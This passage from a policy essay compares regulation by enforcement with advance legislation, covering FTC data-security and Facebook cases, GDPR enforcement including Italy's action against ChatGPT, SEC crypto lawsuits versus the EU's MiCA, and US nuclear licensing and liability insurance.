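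Solove and Hartzog reply that the FTC has been consistent, and that its demands have grown so specific that they resemble rules. But some of their own evidence supports the critics. David Vladeck, a former head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, told them that staff would not bring a close case on data security. Companies can learn from easy cases which practices are plainly bad, but not how much security is enough. The record of cases also grew slowly, because the division responsible for privacy had about 45 people. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, add that an agency's priorities can change with each administration.

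### Two companies that fought

The hotel company Wyndham went to court instead of settling. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole payment-card data from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card numbers in readable text and had no firewalls at critical points. At least one hotel used a system made by Micros Systems with "micros" as both the username and the password.

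Wyndham argued that a business attacked by criminals has not treated its customers unfairly. The Third Circuit answered that companies can be liable for crimes they should have foreseen, and that the statute covers conduct "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC need not wait for injury to occur. Wyndham also warned that the agency would soon sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if it left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell.

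The harder argument was that Wyndham lacked fair notice. Under the US Constitution, the government cannot punish people under a law so vague that they could not have known what it forbade. Wyndham claimed a right to know with "ascertainable certainty" what security the FTC required. Courts apply that demanding standard when they defer to an agency's reading of the law, because an agency may choose a stricter reading than a court would, or change its reading after an election. But Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that the FTC had no interpretation worth deferring to. The court therefore interpreted the statute itself and asked only whether Wyndham could have foreseen that a judge might find its conduct unfair. The statute's test weighs the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security. A company with no firewall at key points could foresee that it might fail that test,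 particularly after the second break-in.

The judges also found that the allegations against Wyndham closely matched those in the FTC's 2006 complaint against CardSystems Solutions. They agreed with Wyndham that consent orders were "of little use" for learning what the law requires, since the orders admit no liability and deal with future conduct. On this view, companies learn more from the FTC's complaints, although these are only accusations. When the court asked how a company in 2008 would have known to read them, the FTC's lawyer said only that a careful general counsel pays attention. Wyndham settled in December 2015, more than seven years after the first break-in, and accepted a 20-year order with no fine.

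LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, did better in court but went out of business. Someone, probably its billing manager, had installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer against company policy. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. In February 2008 a security firm, Tiversa, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file had spread across file-sharing networks. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC filed a complaint against LabMD in 2013. Its own administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency had not shown that anyone had suffered or was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reversed him in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program.

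The Eleventh Circuit threw out the order in June 2018. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly, and considered only whether the order was enforceable. A company that broke an FTC order faced penalties of up to $41,484 per violation, or per day, so the order had to say precisely what it prohibited, and this one prohibited nothing specific. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's (2018) summary of the reasoning, the FTC would have to prove a breach by clear and convincing evidence, which it could never do with a standard as vague as reasonableness. The judges thought the FTC could easily have enforced an order that addressed the actual lapse by requiring LabMD to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs.

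The law firm Debevoise (2018) pointed out in *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* that the ruling cast doubt on most of the FTC's existing data-security orders, which contained similar language. Solove and Hartzog (2018) called the decision narrow and "far from crippling". They were largely right that the agency could adapt, since it began writing more detailed orders. But the two rulings together limit case-by-case enforcement. The FTC may judge past conduct by a broad standard, but an order about future conduct must be closer to a specific rule. If an agency tried to make an unwilling AI developer run a "reasonable" safety program, the developer could raise LabMD's objection, so the agency would first have to learn enough to specify the safeguards.

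### Europe's advance duties and its lead regulators

Under the GDPR, an organization needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, before it uses anyone's personal data. It must tell people how it uses their data, collect no more than it needs and build data protection into its systems. It must assess risky uses beforehand, and it normally has 72 hours to report a data breach to the authorities. Companies rarely need a regulator's permission in advance. Many of the duties are standards, such as "appropriate" security, rather than precise rules.

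The GDPR's maximum fine for the more serious violations is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the FTC, a European authority can impose it for a first offense. Fines since 2018 had reached about €7.1 billion by January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's annual survey, and Ireland accounted for more than half. But the Austrian privacy group noyb calculated from official statistics that only 1.3% of cases before the authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

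Ireland's share comes from the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule. When a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, the authority in the country of its main European office leads the case, and Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all chose Ireland for that office. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the authorities in the other affected countries, which can object. If they cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by a binding vote. This lets a company deal with one regulator instead of 27, but a slow or lenient lead authority can delay or weaken enforcement across the EU.

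A regulation that the EU adopted in late 2025 is meant to speed up cross-border investigations. From April 2027, authorities will generally have 15 months to finish one, or 12 months if the case is simple, with up to 12 additional months for the most complex cases. The European Commission also proposed changes to the substance of the GDPR in November 2025. Its "digital omnibus" bill would narrow the definition of personal data, require companies to report only high-risk breaches, and give them 96 hours to do so.

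### Facebook under both systems

In December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users had kept private, such as their lists of friends. It had also told users that they could restrict what they shared to friends, although apps that those friends installed could still read it. The FTC charged Facebook with deception and finalized a settlement in August 2012. Facebook paid nothing, but it agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to ask for consent before overriding users' settings, and to run a privacy program that outside assessors would check every two years for 20 years.

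The order was in force when Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher, had collected the data in 2014 through a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook also let the quiz gather information about their friends. *The Guardian* reported on the operation in December 2015, and Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not alert the people affected. PwC, the outside assessor under the FTC's order, then reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively between February 2015 and February 2017. The FTC announced an investigation only in March 2018, after a former Cambridge Analytica employee had taken the story to the press.

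Sixteen months later Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue. The GDPR's 4% ceiling would have limited a fine to about $2.2 billion. The FTC could demand so much because Facebook had broken the 2012 order, which had carried no fine. The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors, a written review of each new product, and quarterly certifications from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the deal did not change Facebook's business model and gave its executives too much immunity.

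European regulators had to judge the Cambridge Analytica case under older laws because the conduct predated the GDPR. The British authority fined Facebook £500,000, the most it could, and the Italian authority fined it €1 million. On the day the GDPR took effect, the privacy group noyb complained that Facebook was forcing users to accept personalized advertising. Facebook claimed that the ads were part of its contract with users. The Irish regulator accepted this in its draft decision and proposed a fine of at most €36 million for failing to explain it clearly. Other authorities objected, the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator, and the final fines on Facebook and Instagram totaled €390 million.

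| Sanction | Conduct | Time from conduct to sanction | What changed in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC order, August 2012, no fine | Privacy changes of December 2009 | 2 years 8 months | Consent before overriding settings; outside assessments |
| UK fine, October 2018, £500,000 | Data collection by Kogan's quiz, 2014 | About 4 years | Little, since Facebook had already restricted apps' access to friends' data |
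| FTC penalty, July 2019, $5 billion | The same data collection and other breaches of the 2012 order | About 5 years | Board committee, product reviews, certifications by the chief executive |
| Irish fines, January 2023, €390 million | Legal basis for personalized ads, from May 2018 | 4 years 7 months | Meta changed its legal basis, then offered a choice between consent and a paid subscription |
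| Irish fine, May 2023, €1.2 billion | Transfers of data to the US after a court ruling of July 2020 | 2 years 10 months | Little, since a new EU–US agreement allowed transfers two months later |
| Irish fine, December 2024, €251 million | Security breach of September 2018 | 6 years 3 months | Little, since Facebook had fixed the flaw within days of finding it |

Europe was slower than the US even though it had a statute in place. The FTC took less time to penalize Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica story broke than Ireland took to reach any of these three penalties, largely because the FTC only had to show that Facebook had broken an existing order. Under the GDPR, authorities and courts did address whether Facebook could make tracking for advertising a condition of using the service, which the FTC's cases had not covered. But they took more than five years to get Meta to offer Europeans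 a choice.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The EU adopted the GDPR more than six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used it to take the chatbot offline within months. On March 20, 2023, a bug exposed some users' data. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante opened its inquiry on its own initiative after reading press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

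On April 11 the Garante said it would lift the ban if OpenAI took certain steps, and ChatGPT returned later that month. OpenAI made its privacy policy easier to find and gave Europeans a form for refusing to let it train its models on their data, according to the IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. These changes were modest, but the Garante got them quickly, about five months after ChatGPT's launch.

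A final decision took much longer. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had not notified the regulator of the breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before it started training on personal data, had explained its practices poorly, and had no system for checking users' ages. The Garante also faulted OpenAI for failing to run an information campaign ordered in 2023, and demanded a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

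Rome's trial court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, because the wrong regulator had made it. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish authority recognized as OpenAI's European base on February 15, 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its charges. The judge accepted that the Garante had opened the case lawfully. But under a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, a pending case moves to the lead authority if a company establishes its main European office before a final decision. The Garante should therefore have sent the case to the Irish authority, as some other national authorities had done.

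The Garante had tried to divide the case by sending Ireland the ongoing violations and keeping those it considered complete before February 2024. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. The distinction would also have forced a court to decide what kind of violation had occurred before deciding which regulator was competent to investigate it.

The court decided the case on that ground and did not examine the others. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga complained that nobody therefore learned whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Three years of proceedings did not resolve the most important question for other developers, which was whether a company may train a model on personal data gathered from the web. The European Commission's 2025 proposal would partly settle this by statute,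 confirming that developers can rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for training.

The ruling makes the location of a company's office very important. In January 2025 the Garante restricted the handling of Italian users' data by the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot, within days of its surge in popularity (Garante, 2026). National authorities can act this way against a company with no European base. If the company has one, they can still take provisional measures in an emergency, but the lead authority normally makes the final decision. The power to restrict data processing suits a catastrophic risk better than the GDPR's fines do, since a regulator can use it to stop a service before finishing an investigation. But the Garante acted only when prompted by a visible incident, and a ban on processing Italians' data does not stop people elsewhere from using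 the model.

### What the GDPR cost

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Most of the apps that disappeared had few users, but nobody can tell beforehand which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of new apps will eventually mean fewer successful ones. From a model of how apps enter the market and how people choose among them, the paper estimates that the GDPR would reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third in the long run.

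That figure depends heavily on the model and on attributing the whole change to the GDPR. Developers sell the same apps worldwide, so there is no clean comparison group unaffected by the law, and Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store at the time. The estimate also excludes any benefits to users from better privacy, much as Peltzman's estimate for medicines excluded the disasters that drug regulation might have prevented.

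Studies of investment have a more natural comparison. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after May 2018. The number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to the American number. The method assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved in parallel. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the gap also overstates Europe's loss, because each moved deal both lowers the European count and raises the American one. The study also covers only the first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how strict the regulators would be.

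Some of the GDPR's early effects did fade. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and the outside firms that supplied them with advertising, analytics and similar tools. A week after the GDPR took effect, the websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers. They were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Google and Facebook, two of the companies that the law's supporters most wanted to restrain, gained share. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, though it persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

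The GDPR appears to have had a lasting effect on how much data firms keep. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider and found that after two years European firms stored 26% less data, and did 15% less computing, than expected from the trend at comparable American firms. They estimated that the law had the same effect as making data 20% more expensive. Whether storing less is a loss depends on the data, since one purpose of the law was to stop companies from keeping information they did not need.

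There is less evidence on the benefits, but people did use their new rights. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, studied a firm that tracked visitors to online travel sites. After the GDPR, about one in eight consumers disappeared from its records, apparently because they had refused consent. The firm could track the remaining consumers for longer than before, probably because many privacy-conscious people had previously deleted their cookies, which made one person look like several short-lived visitors. Advertisers paid more for each remaining consumer, which offset part of the firm's lost revenue.

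## Crypto-assets: lawsuits by the US securities regulator and Europe's MiCA regulation

The United States and the EU also took different approaches to crypto-assets, which are digital tokens whose ownership is recorded on a shared online ledger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments, sued token sellers and exchanges under laws from the 1930s. The EU wrote a new law, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA). In 2025 new leaders took over the SEC and dropped most of its largest crypto cases, so the comparison also gives some evidence of how long each approach lasts.

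### Orange groves and tokens

A company that sells securities, such as shares or bonds, to the American public must register the sale with the SEC and publish detailed information about its business, unless an exemption applies. In 1933 Congress included "investment contracts" in its list of securities but did not define the term. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove, along with contracts under which it would tend the trees and share out the profits. The Court held that an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

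A startup fits this test fairly well if it sells tokens to raise money and promises to build something that will make them valuable. Bitcoin fits badly because it has no promoter. *Regulation by Enforcement* (Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, 2024) explains that courts have also disagreed for decades about what makes an enterprise "common". Some judges require investors to pool their money and share the returns, while others only ask whether the investors depend on the promoter.

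The hardest cases involve tokens that have a promoter but that people buy from strangers on an exchange, so the promoter may never receive the buyers' money. If these trades count as securities transactions, the exchange must register with the SEC and follow rules written for stock markets.

### The SEC's campaign

In July 2017, the SEC published a report concluding that an online venture called The DAO had sold securities when it sold tokens. It brought no charges. That December it settled with Munchee, a California company that had been selling tokens to pay for improvements to its restaurant-review app. SEC staff contacted Munchee on the second day of the sale, and the company refunded about 40 buyers and accepted an order without a fine. Other companies could learn from the order that giving a token a practical use would not keep it outside securities law.

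Sometimes the SEC acted before the public could buy a token. In October 2019 it got an emergency court order against the messaging company Telegram, which was about to deliver tokens that investors had bought in advance for $1.7 billion. A judge blocked the delivery, and Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion. The SEC's penalties varied in ways that were hard to interpret. Block.one, which had raised about $4 billion from a token sale, settled in 2019 for $24 million, less than 1% of that amount.

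In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple Labs over its sales of a token called XRP. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had sold investment contracts when it dealt directly with institutions, but not when it sold XRP through exchanges, where buyers could not know whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, in the same New York courthouse, rejected that distinction. Neither judge was bound by the other's ruling. Rakoff's case concerned Terraform Labs, whose two main tokens had collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion.

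Coinbase, the largest American exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase in June 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange, and that December it turned down the request for rules. According to the Third Circuit (2025), the SEC explained its refusal in a single paragraph, saying that it disagreed with Coinbase's concerns, had higher priorities, and might prefer to gather information through incremental action first. The court found this explanation inadequate and told the SEC to provide a better one, but did not order it to write rules. In the enforcement case, a New York judge had already allowed most of the SEC's claims to go ahead.

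The economic consultancy Cornerstone Research counts these cases each year in *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*. The SEC brought 20 in 2021, 30 in 2022 and a peak of about 47 in 2023. It brought 33 in 2024, half of them in the two months before the presidential election. In 2025 it brought 13, the fewest since 2017, and five of those came before its chair, Gary Gensler, left in January. In the 2025 edition, Chernin puts that year's penalties at $142 million, less than 3% of the 2024 total. That comparison exaggerates the drop, because a single settlement with Terraform accounted for about $4.5 billion of the 2024 total.

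The new leadership first set up a Crypto Task Force and, in announcing it, accused the old Commission of regulating crypto "retroactively and reactively", according to Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Mid-Year Update* (2025). A month later the SEC replaced its crypto enforcement unit with one that had fewer lawyers for crypto cases. It dismissed the Coinbase case in February 2025 and the cases against two other exchanges, Kraken and Binance, over the next three months. It said it had dropped the Coinbase case to help reform its approach to the industry, not because of any judgment about the merits. Some of the fall in crypto cases was not specific to crypto. Debevoise's *SEC's Enforcement Division Issues 2025 Report That Shuns Knuckleballs* (2026) reports that SEC enforcement actions of all kinds declined significantly in the 2025 fiscal year.

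### Did companies have fair warning?

American agencies can generally choose between writing rules and bringing cases. The Supreme Court said so in a 1947 case involving the SEC, reasoning that some principles have to develop gradually because nobody can foresee every situation. But an agency must be reasonably consistent. One appeals court said it cannot go from case to case "like a bee buzzing from flower to flower" and make up the rules on the way.

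Critics of the SEC's crypto cases call them "regulation by enforcement" and say companies learned the rules only when the agency sued them. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating Blockchain and Crypto Technology via Enforcement* (2024) argues that this approach left companies confused and out of compliance. An article from the Federalist Society points out that people had been trading XRP since 2013, seven years before the SEC alleged that it was an unregistered security. SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda, a Republican, said that lawsuits do not give the agency the comments from investors and other outsiders that it would get by proposing a rule.

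Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director under Gensler, replied that the law was long established and that investors were being hurt while the industry complained. In *What's Past is Prologue*, Grewal (2024) also denied that innovation and compliance were incompatible. Gensler dismissed the critics' phrase, saying "I just call it 'enforcement.'" On this view, the companies understood the law and wanted an exemption from it.

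Brummer, Yadav and Zaring place agencies' motives on a continuum without taking a side. At one end, a regulator that is unsure what to do proceeds case by case to keep any mistake small. At the other, a regulator sues to avoid the public comment and court review that come with a rule. They also describe how, around 2000, the SEC was worried about companies that gave important news to favored analysts before telling the public, and considered bringing test cases for insider trading. It decided to write a rule instead, so that people could comment and the requirement would be better targeted.

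The SEC had the better argument about companies that sold new tokens to raise money. It had warned them in 2017 through the DAO report and the Munchee order, and courts mostly agreed with the agency when such companies fought. The critics had a stronger case about exchanges, since two judges in the same courthouse disagreed on how to apply *Howey* to them. Goforth, in an article also called *Regulation by Enforcement*, recalls that Gensler told a conference in August 2021 that Congress should give the SEC more authority over crypto trading and lending platforms. The SEC could want clearer powers and still have the authority it was using, but asking for them made it awkward to insist that the law had always been clear.

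It is harder to determine whether the industry wanted clarity or leniency, because the SEC has since offered both together. In August 2026 it proposed its first rules designed for crypto offerings. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) explains that companies could raise up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million in any 12 months, without registering. These exemptions make the proposal lenient as well as clear, since a clear rule could instead have required full registration. The proposal builds on a March 2026 interpretation, under which a token that is not itself a security can still become the subject of an investment contract if the seller leads buyers to expect profits from work it promises to do.

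### What everyone missed at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, from the Bahamas. A smaller affiliate, FTX US, served Americans. In early November 2022 a news site reported that his trading firm, Alameda Research, depended heavily on a token FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX could not pay them and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. Alameda had been using customers' deposits, and about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

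American regulators knew FTX well but did not know what was in its accounts. The chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, told senators that he and his staff had met with FTX ten times in 14 months about one application. In August 2022, the agency that insures bank deposits ordered FTX US to stop suggesting that this insurance covered its customers. The SEC charged Bankman-Fried in December, after the money was gone.

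The SEC's campaign mostly concerned whether tokens and exchanges should have registered, and a lawsuit over registration might not have exposed the missing deposits. Registration itself might have brought inspections and rules for holding customers' money, but the main exchange was abroad and officially turned Americans away. Enforcement against offshore exchanges was still possible. Binance, which was also offshore, agreed in 2023 to pay US authorities $4.3 billion over failures to prevent money laundering and sanctions violations.

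The Bahamas had already passed a comprehensive statute on digital assets in 2020 and registered FTX's local company under it in 2021, but its regulator missed the fraud too. FTX's customers in Japan did much better and could start withdrawing their assets in February 2023. After enormous thefts from two Japanese exchanges, Mt. Gox before 2014 and Coincheck in 2018, the government had required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own and hold most of the tokens offline. LedgerX, an American subsidiary of FTX that had to keep customers' property separate under CFTC supervision, also stayed solvent. A specific duty to separate customers' assets, together with a regulator that checked, protected customers in a way that a license alone did not.

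FTX's administrators recovered more than $14 billion, partly by selling a stake in the AI developer Anthropic that had risen sharply in value. In October 2024, a court approved a plan to pay most customers about 119% of their claims, which were based on the depressed token prices of November 2022. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $16,900 and could expect about $20,000, when a bitcoin cost over $60,000. Even this partial compensation depended on luck with the company's investments, and it would have been impossible if the victims had lost their lives instead of money.

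### Licenses in advance: MiCA

The EU legislated in anticipation of harm. In June 2019 Facebook announced plans for Libra, a private currency for its billions of users, and European governments feared it could weaken their control over money. The European Commission proposed MiCA in September 2020. Negotiators reached a political agreement in June 2022, more than four months before FTX failed, and the EU adopted the law in 2023.

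MiCA avoids some of the *Howey* problem by imposing duties on tokens that are not securities. Its strictest rules apply to stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually that of one dollar or euro.

| Activity | Permission required | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing a stablecoin tied to one currency | License as a bank or electronic-money company | Redeem at face value on demand, hold reserves, pay no interest |
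| Issuing a token tied to several currencies or other assets | Authorization as an issuer, or as a bank | Hold reserves and capital, report to the regulator |
| Offering most other tokens | None, but the company must notify a regulator | Publish an accurate description of the token and its risks |
| Running an exchange or storing customers' tokens | License from one national regulator, valid across the EU | Keep customers' assets separate, hold capital, handle complaints |

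MiCA's stablecoin rules took effect in June 2024 and the rest that December. Countries could let existing companies continue without a license until July 1, 2026, though several chose a shorter period. Exchanges therefore had to comply fully four to six years after the Commission's proposal, depending on the country. The SEC stopped Munchee in two days, but after eight years of cases it still had not established which rules applied to exchanges.

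MiCA has changed the market. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, did not seek a license, and major exchanges stopped offering its token to European customers by early 2025. Tether objected, among other things, to the rule that issuers keep at least 30% of their reserves in bank deposits, or 60% for the largest stablecoins. The rule makes it easier to redeem tokens quickly in normal times, but the objection had some merit because the rule also exposes issuers to trouble at banks. In March 2023 a rival stablecoin, USDC, fell to about 87 cents because its issuer had $3.3 billion on deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed.

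Licensing has been uneven, for much the same reason as under the GDPR: a company can choose its home regulator and then operate throughout the EU. Malta licensed several large exchanges within weeks of the start of licensing. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national regulators, reviewed one of Malta's decisions in July 2025 and found that the regulator had granted the license before resolving some important issues. Two months later the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for the European authority to supervise the largest companies directly, and France warned that it might challenge licenses from other countries. In December the Commission proposed moving supervision of all crypto companies to the European level. Companies in Poland, by contrast, had no regulator to apply to, because the president vetoed the national law that would have put one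 in charge.

MiCA does not cover lending, unique digital collectibles, or services that operate with no company in control. Europeans can still use an unlicensed foreign exchange that did not solicit them. Tokens that count as securities fall under older laws, so regulators still have to decide which tokens are securities.

### Congress passes one bill and blocks another

The United States now has a comprehensive statute for stablecoins. President Trump signed the GENIUS Act in July 2025, after it passed both chambers with substantial Democratic support. Issuers must back each token fully with cash, short-term government debt or similarly safe assets, and publish the makeup of their reserves every month. They may not pay interest to holders. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders' claims come before those of other creditors. The act also specifies that a licensed issuer's stablecoins are not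 securities, which removes them from the dispute over how *Howey* applies to crypto-assets. It takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

A broader bill, the Clarity Act, would divide responsibility for other tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. The House of Representatives passed a version in July 2025. On September 15, 2026, the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing it, short of the 60 votes required, with every Democrat and four Republicans opposed, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). The bill was more than 600 pages long. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported that opponents thought it was too lenient and objected that it gave most of the oversight to the CFTC, which is much smaller than the SEC.

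Democrats also wanted ethics rules to stop the president and other officials from profiting from crypto. A week before the vote, the Republican senator Thom Tillis predicted that the bill would fail unless the White House compromised on these rules (Everett, 2026, *Senate Republicans say crypto bill likely to fail*). In mid-November Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading sponsor, was still defending the bill against Democrats' objections (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

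### What a change of leadership can undo

The SEC reversed course in 2025 without Congress changing the securities laws. Investors could not easily have challenged the reversal in court because, as Brummer, Yadav and Zaring note, the Supreme Court generally treats an agency's decision not to enforce a law as beyond judicial review. The dismissals also prevented precedents from forming. Coinbase had won permission to take the *Howey* question to the federal appeals court in New York before trial, and both sides had appealed in the Ripple case. The SEC dropped the Coinbase case, and in August 2025 it and Ripple abandoned their appeals, so the appeals court never resolved the disagreement between Torres and Rakoff.

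A final court judgment proved harder to undo. Torres had fined Ripple $125 million in 2024 and ordered it not to break the law again. The new SEC and Ripple asked her to lift the order and let the company keep most of the money. She refused, and the penalty stood. An agency has more control over settlements it made without a court. In December 2025, for example, the FTC canceled its own order against an AI company.

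Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair in April 2025, evidently worries that a successor could undo his own work just as easily. When he presented the proposed crypto rules, he called legislation "indispensable" to keep "a future rogue regulator" from unwinding them (*SEC Chair Atkins on Regulation Crypto Assets*). A finished rule would give him some protection, because a successor could drop a lawsuit with a short court filing but would have to invite comments and justify the decision to repeal a rule.

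The short record so far suggests that statutes last longer than case-by-case enforcement. MiCA remains intact, though the Commission is seeking to change who enforces it, and the GENIUS Act has not yet faced an administration that opposes it. Statutes can also be delayed or weakened. Colorado postponed its AI law, and the Commission has proposed weakening parts of the GDPR. But legislatures have to make such changes in public and by majority vote.

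Passing a statute does not guarantee that it will be enforced. The Securities Act dates from 1933, yet its application to crypto changed within weeks of the January 2025 presidential inauguration. One safeguard is to let several parties enforce the law. Oregon's attorney general sued Coinbase under state securities law in April 2025, less than two months after the SEC dropped its case, and argued that states had to fill the enforcement gap. The SEC's proposed rules would preempt some state securities laws for the token offerings they cover, leaving fewer parties able to act when the SEC chooses not to.

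## Nuclear power: licensing before the first commercial accident

Congress required drug companies to test medicines for safety only after one had killed more than 100 people, but it regulated nuclear power before any American commercial plant had had an accident. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a federal license for every civilian reactor, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power plant started up. Engineers already had a little experience with reactor accidents, since the core of a Canadian research reactor had partly melted in 1952.

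Until 1954 only the federal government could own reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own them with a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made nuclear weapons and promoted civilian nuclear power. A utility needed one permit to build a plant and a second to run it. The Act required "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public" and left the AEC to decide what that meant for pipes, pumps and the distance to the nearest town. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over licensing so that the same agency would no longer both promote and regulate nuclear power.

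### An accident too large to insure

In March 1957, a Brookhaven National Laboratory report for the AEC, WASH-740, estimated how bad a reactor accident could be. In its worst case, a reactor 30 miles from a city of a million people would release half of its radioactive fission products, killing about 3,400 people, injuring 43,000, and causing up to $7 billion in property damage. The laboratory did not calculate a probability, but the experts it consulted guessed at anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year, a range too wide to be much help in setting insurance premiums.

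Ordinary liability could not cover such a loss. American insurers pooled their money and could still offer only $60 million in coverage per plant, less than 1% of the worst-case property damage. Trout (2025) recounts in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that utilities largely refused to enter the market without affordable insurance, evidently because they feared bankruptcy. Under Shavell's judgment-proof argument, they would have built plants anyway, because a utility cannot be made to pay for damage beyond its assets.

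The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 solved the utilities' problem by capping liability for an accident. A utility bought the $60 million of private insurance, the government promised the next $500 million, and nobody owed the victims anything beyond that. The combined $560 million was about 8% of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. The Act also protected equipment suppliers, which had feared lawsuits as much as the utilities had.

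Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. Under the current rules, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the reactors in the pool contribute up to $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if necessary. With 95 reactors in the pool, the insurance, contributions and surcharge total just over $16 billion. If the damage exceeded that total, Congress would decide whether to provide more. The arrangement runs until the end of 2065.

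The pool reduces the judgment-proof problem, because victims can draw on the assets of the whole industry. It also gives each owner a reason to worry about safety at other companies' plants. But the money could run out. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including cleanup, at more than 20 trillion yen, very roughly ten times what the American pool could pay. Critics therefore see the cap as an unjustified subsidy, while supporters answer that victims can count on payment that ordinary lawsuits might deliver more slowly or not at all, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018).

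### Choosing a worst case

The AEC still had to decide which reactors were safe enough, without any accident data. It required applicants to analyze the worst accident that engineers considered credible and show that the plant could withstand it. This "design-basis accident" was typically the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. Fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it melts if the water is gone for long. Applicants had to show that emergency pumps would replace the water even if one safety component failed, and that a thick containment building would hold in any radioactive material that escaped from the reactor.

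One advantage of this method for a new technology is that nobody needs to know how likely the accident is. But it relies on the chosen accident being a good test of the others. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), in *The Need For Change*, called this reliance a major flaw in nuclear regulation. Regulators and companies had assumed that if they could control the big break, they need not worry much about smaller ones. A big break happens too fast for people to respond, so designers automated the response. A small leak is slow enough for operators to intervene, and they may make mistakes when they do. Applicants also did not have to analyze the effects of two systems failing independently.

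### An event tree

In 1972 the AEC commissioned a study that used a different method, probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, use a diagram called an event tree to trace what could go wrong next, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

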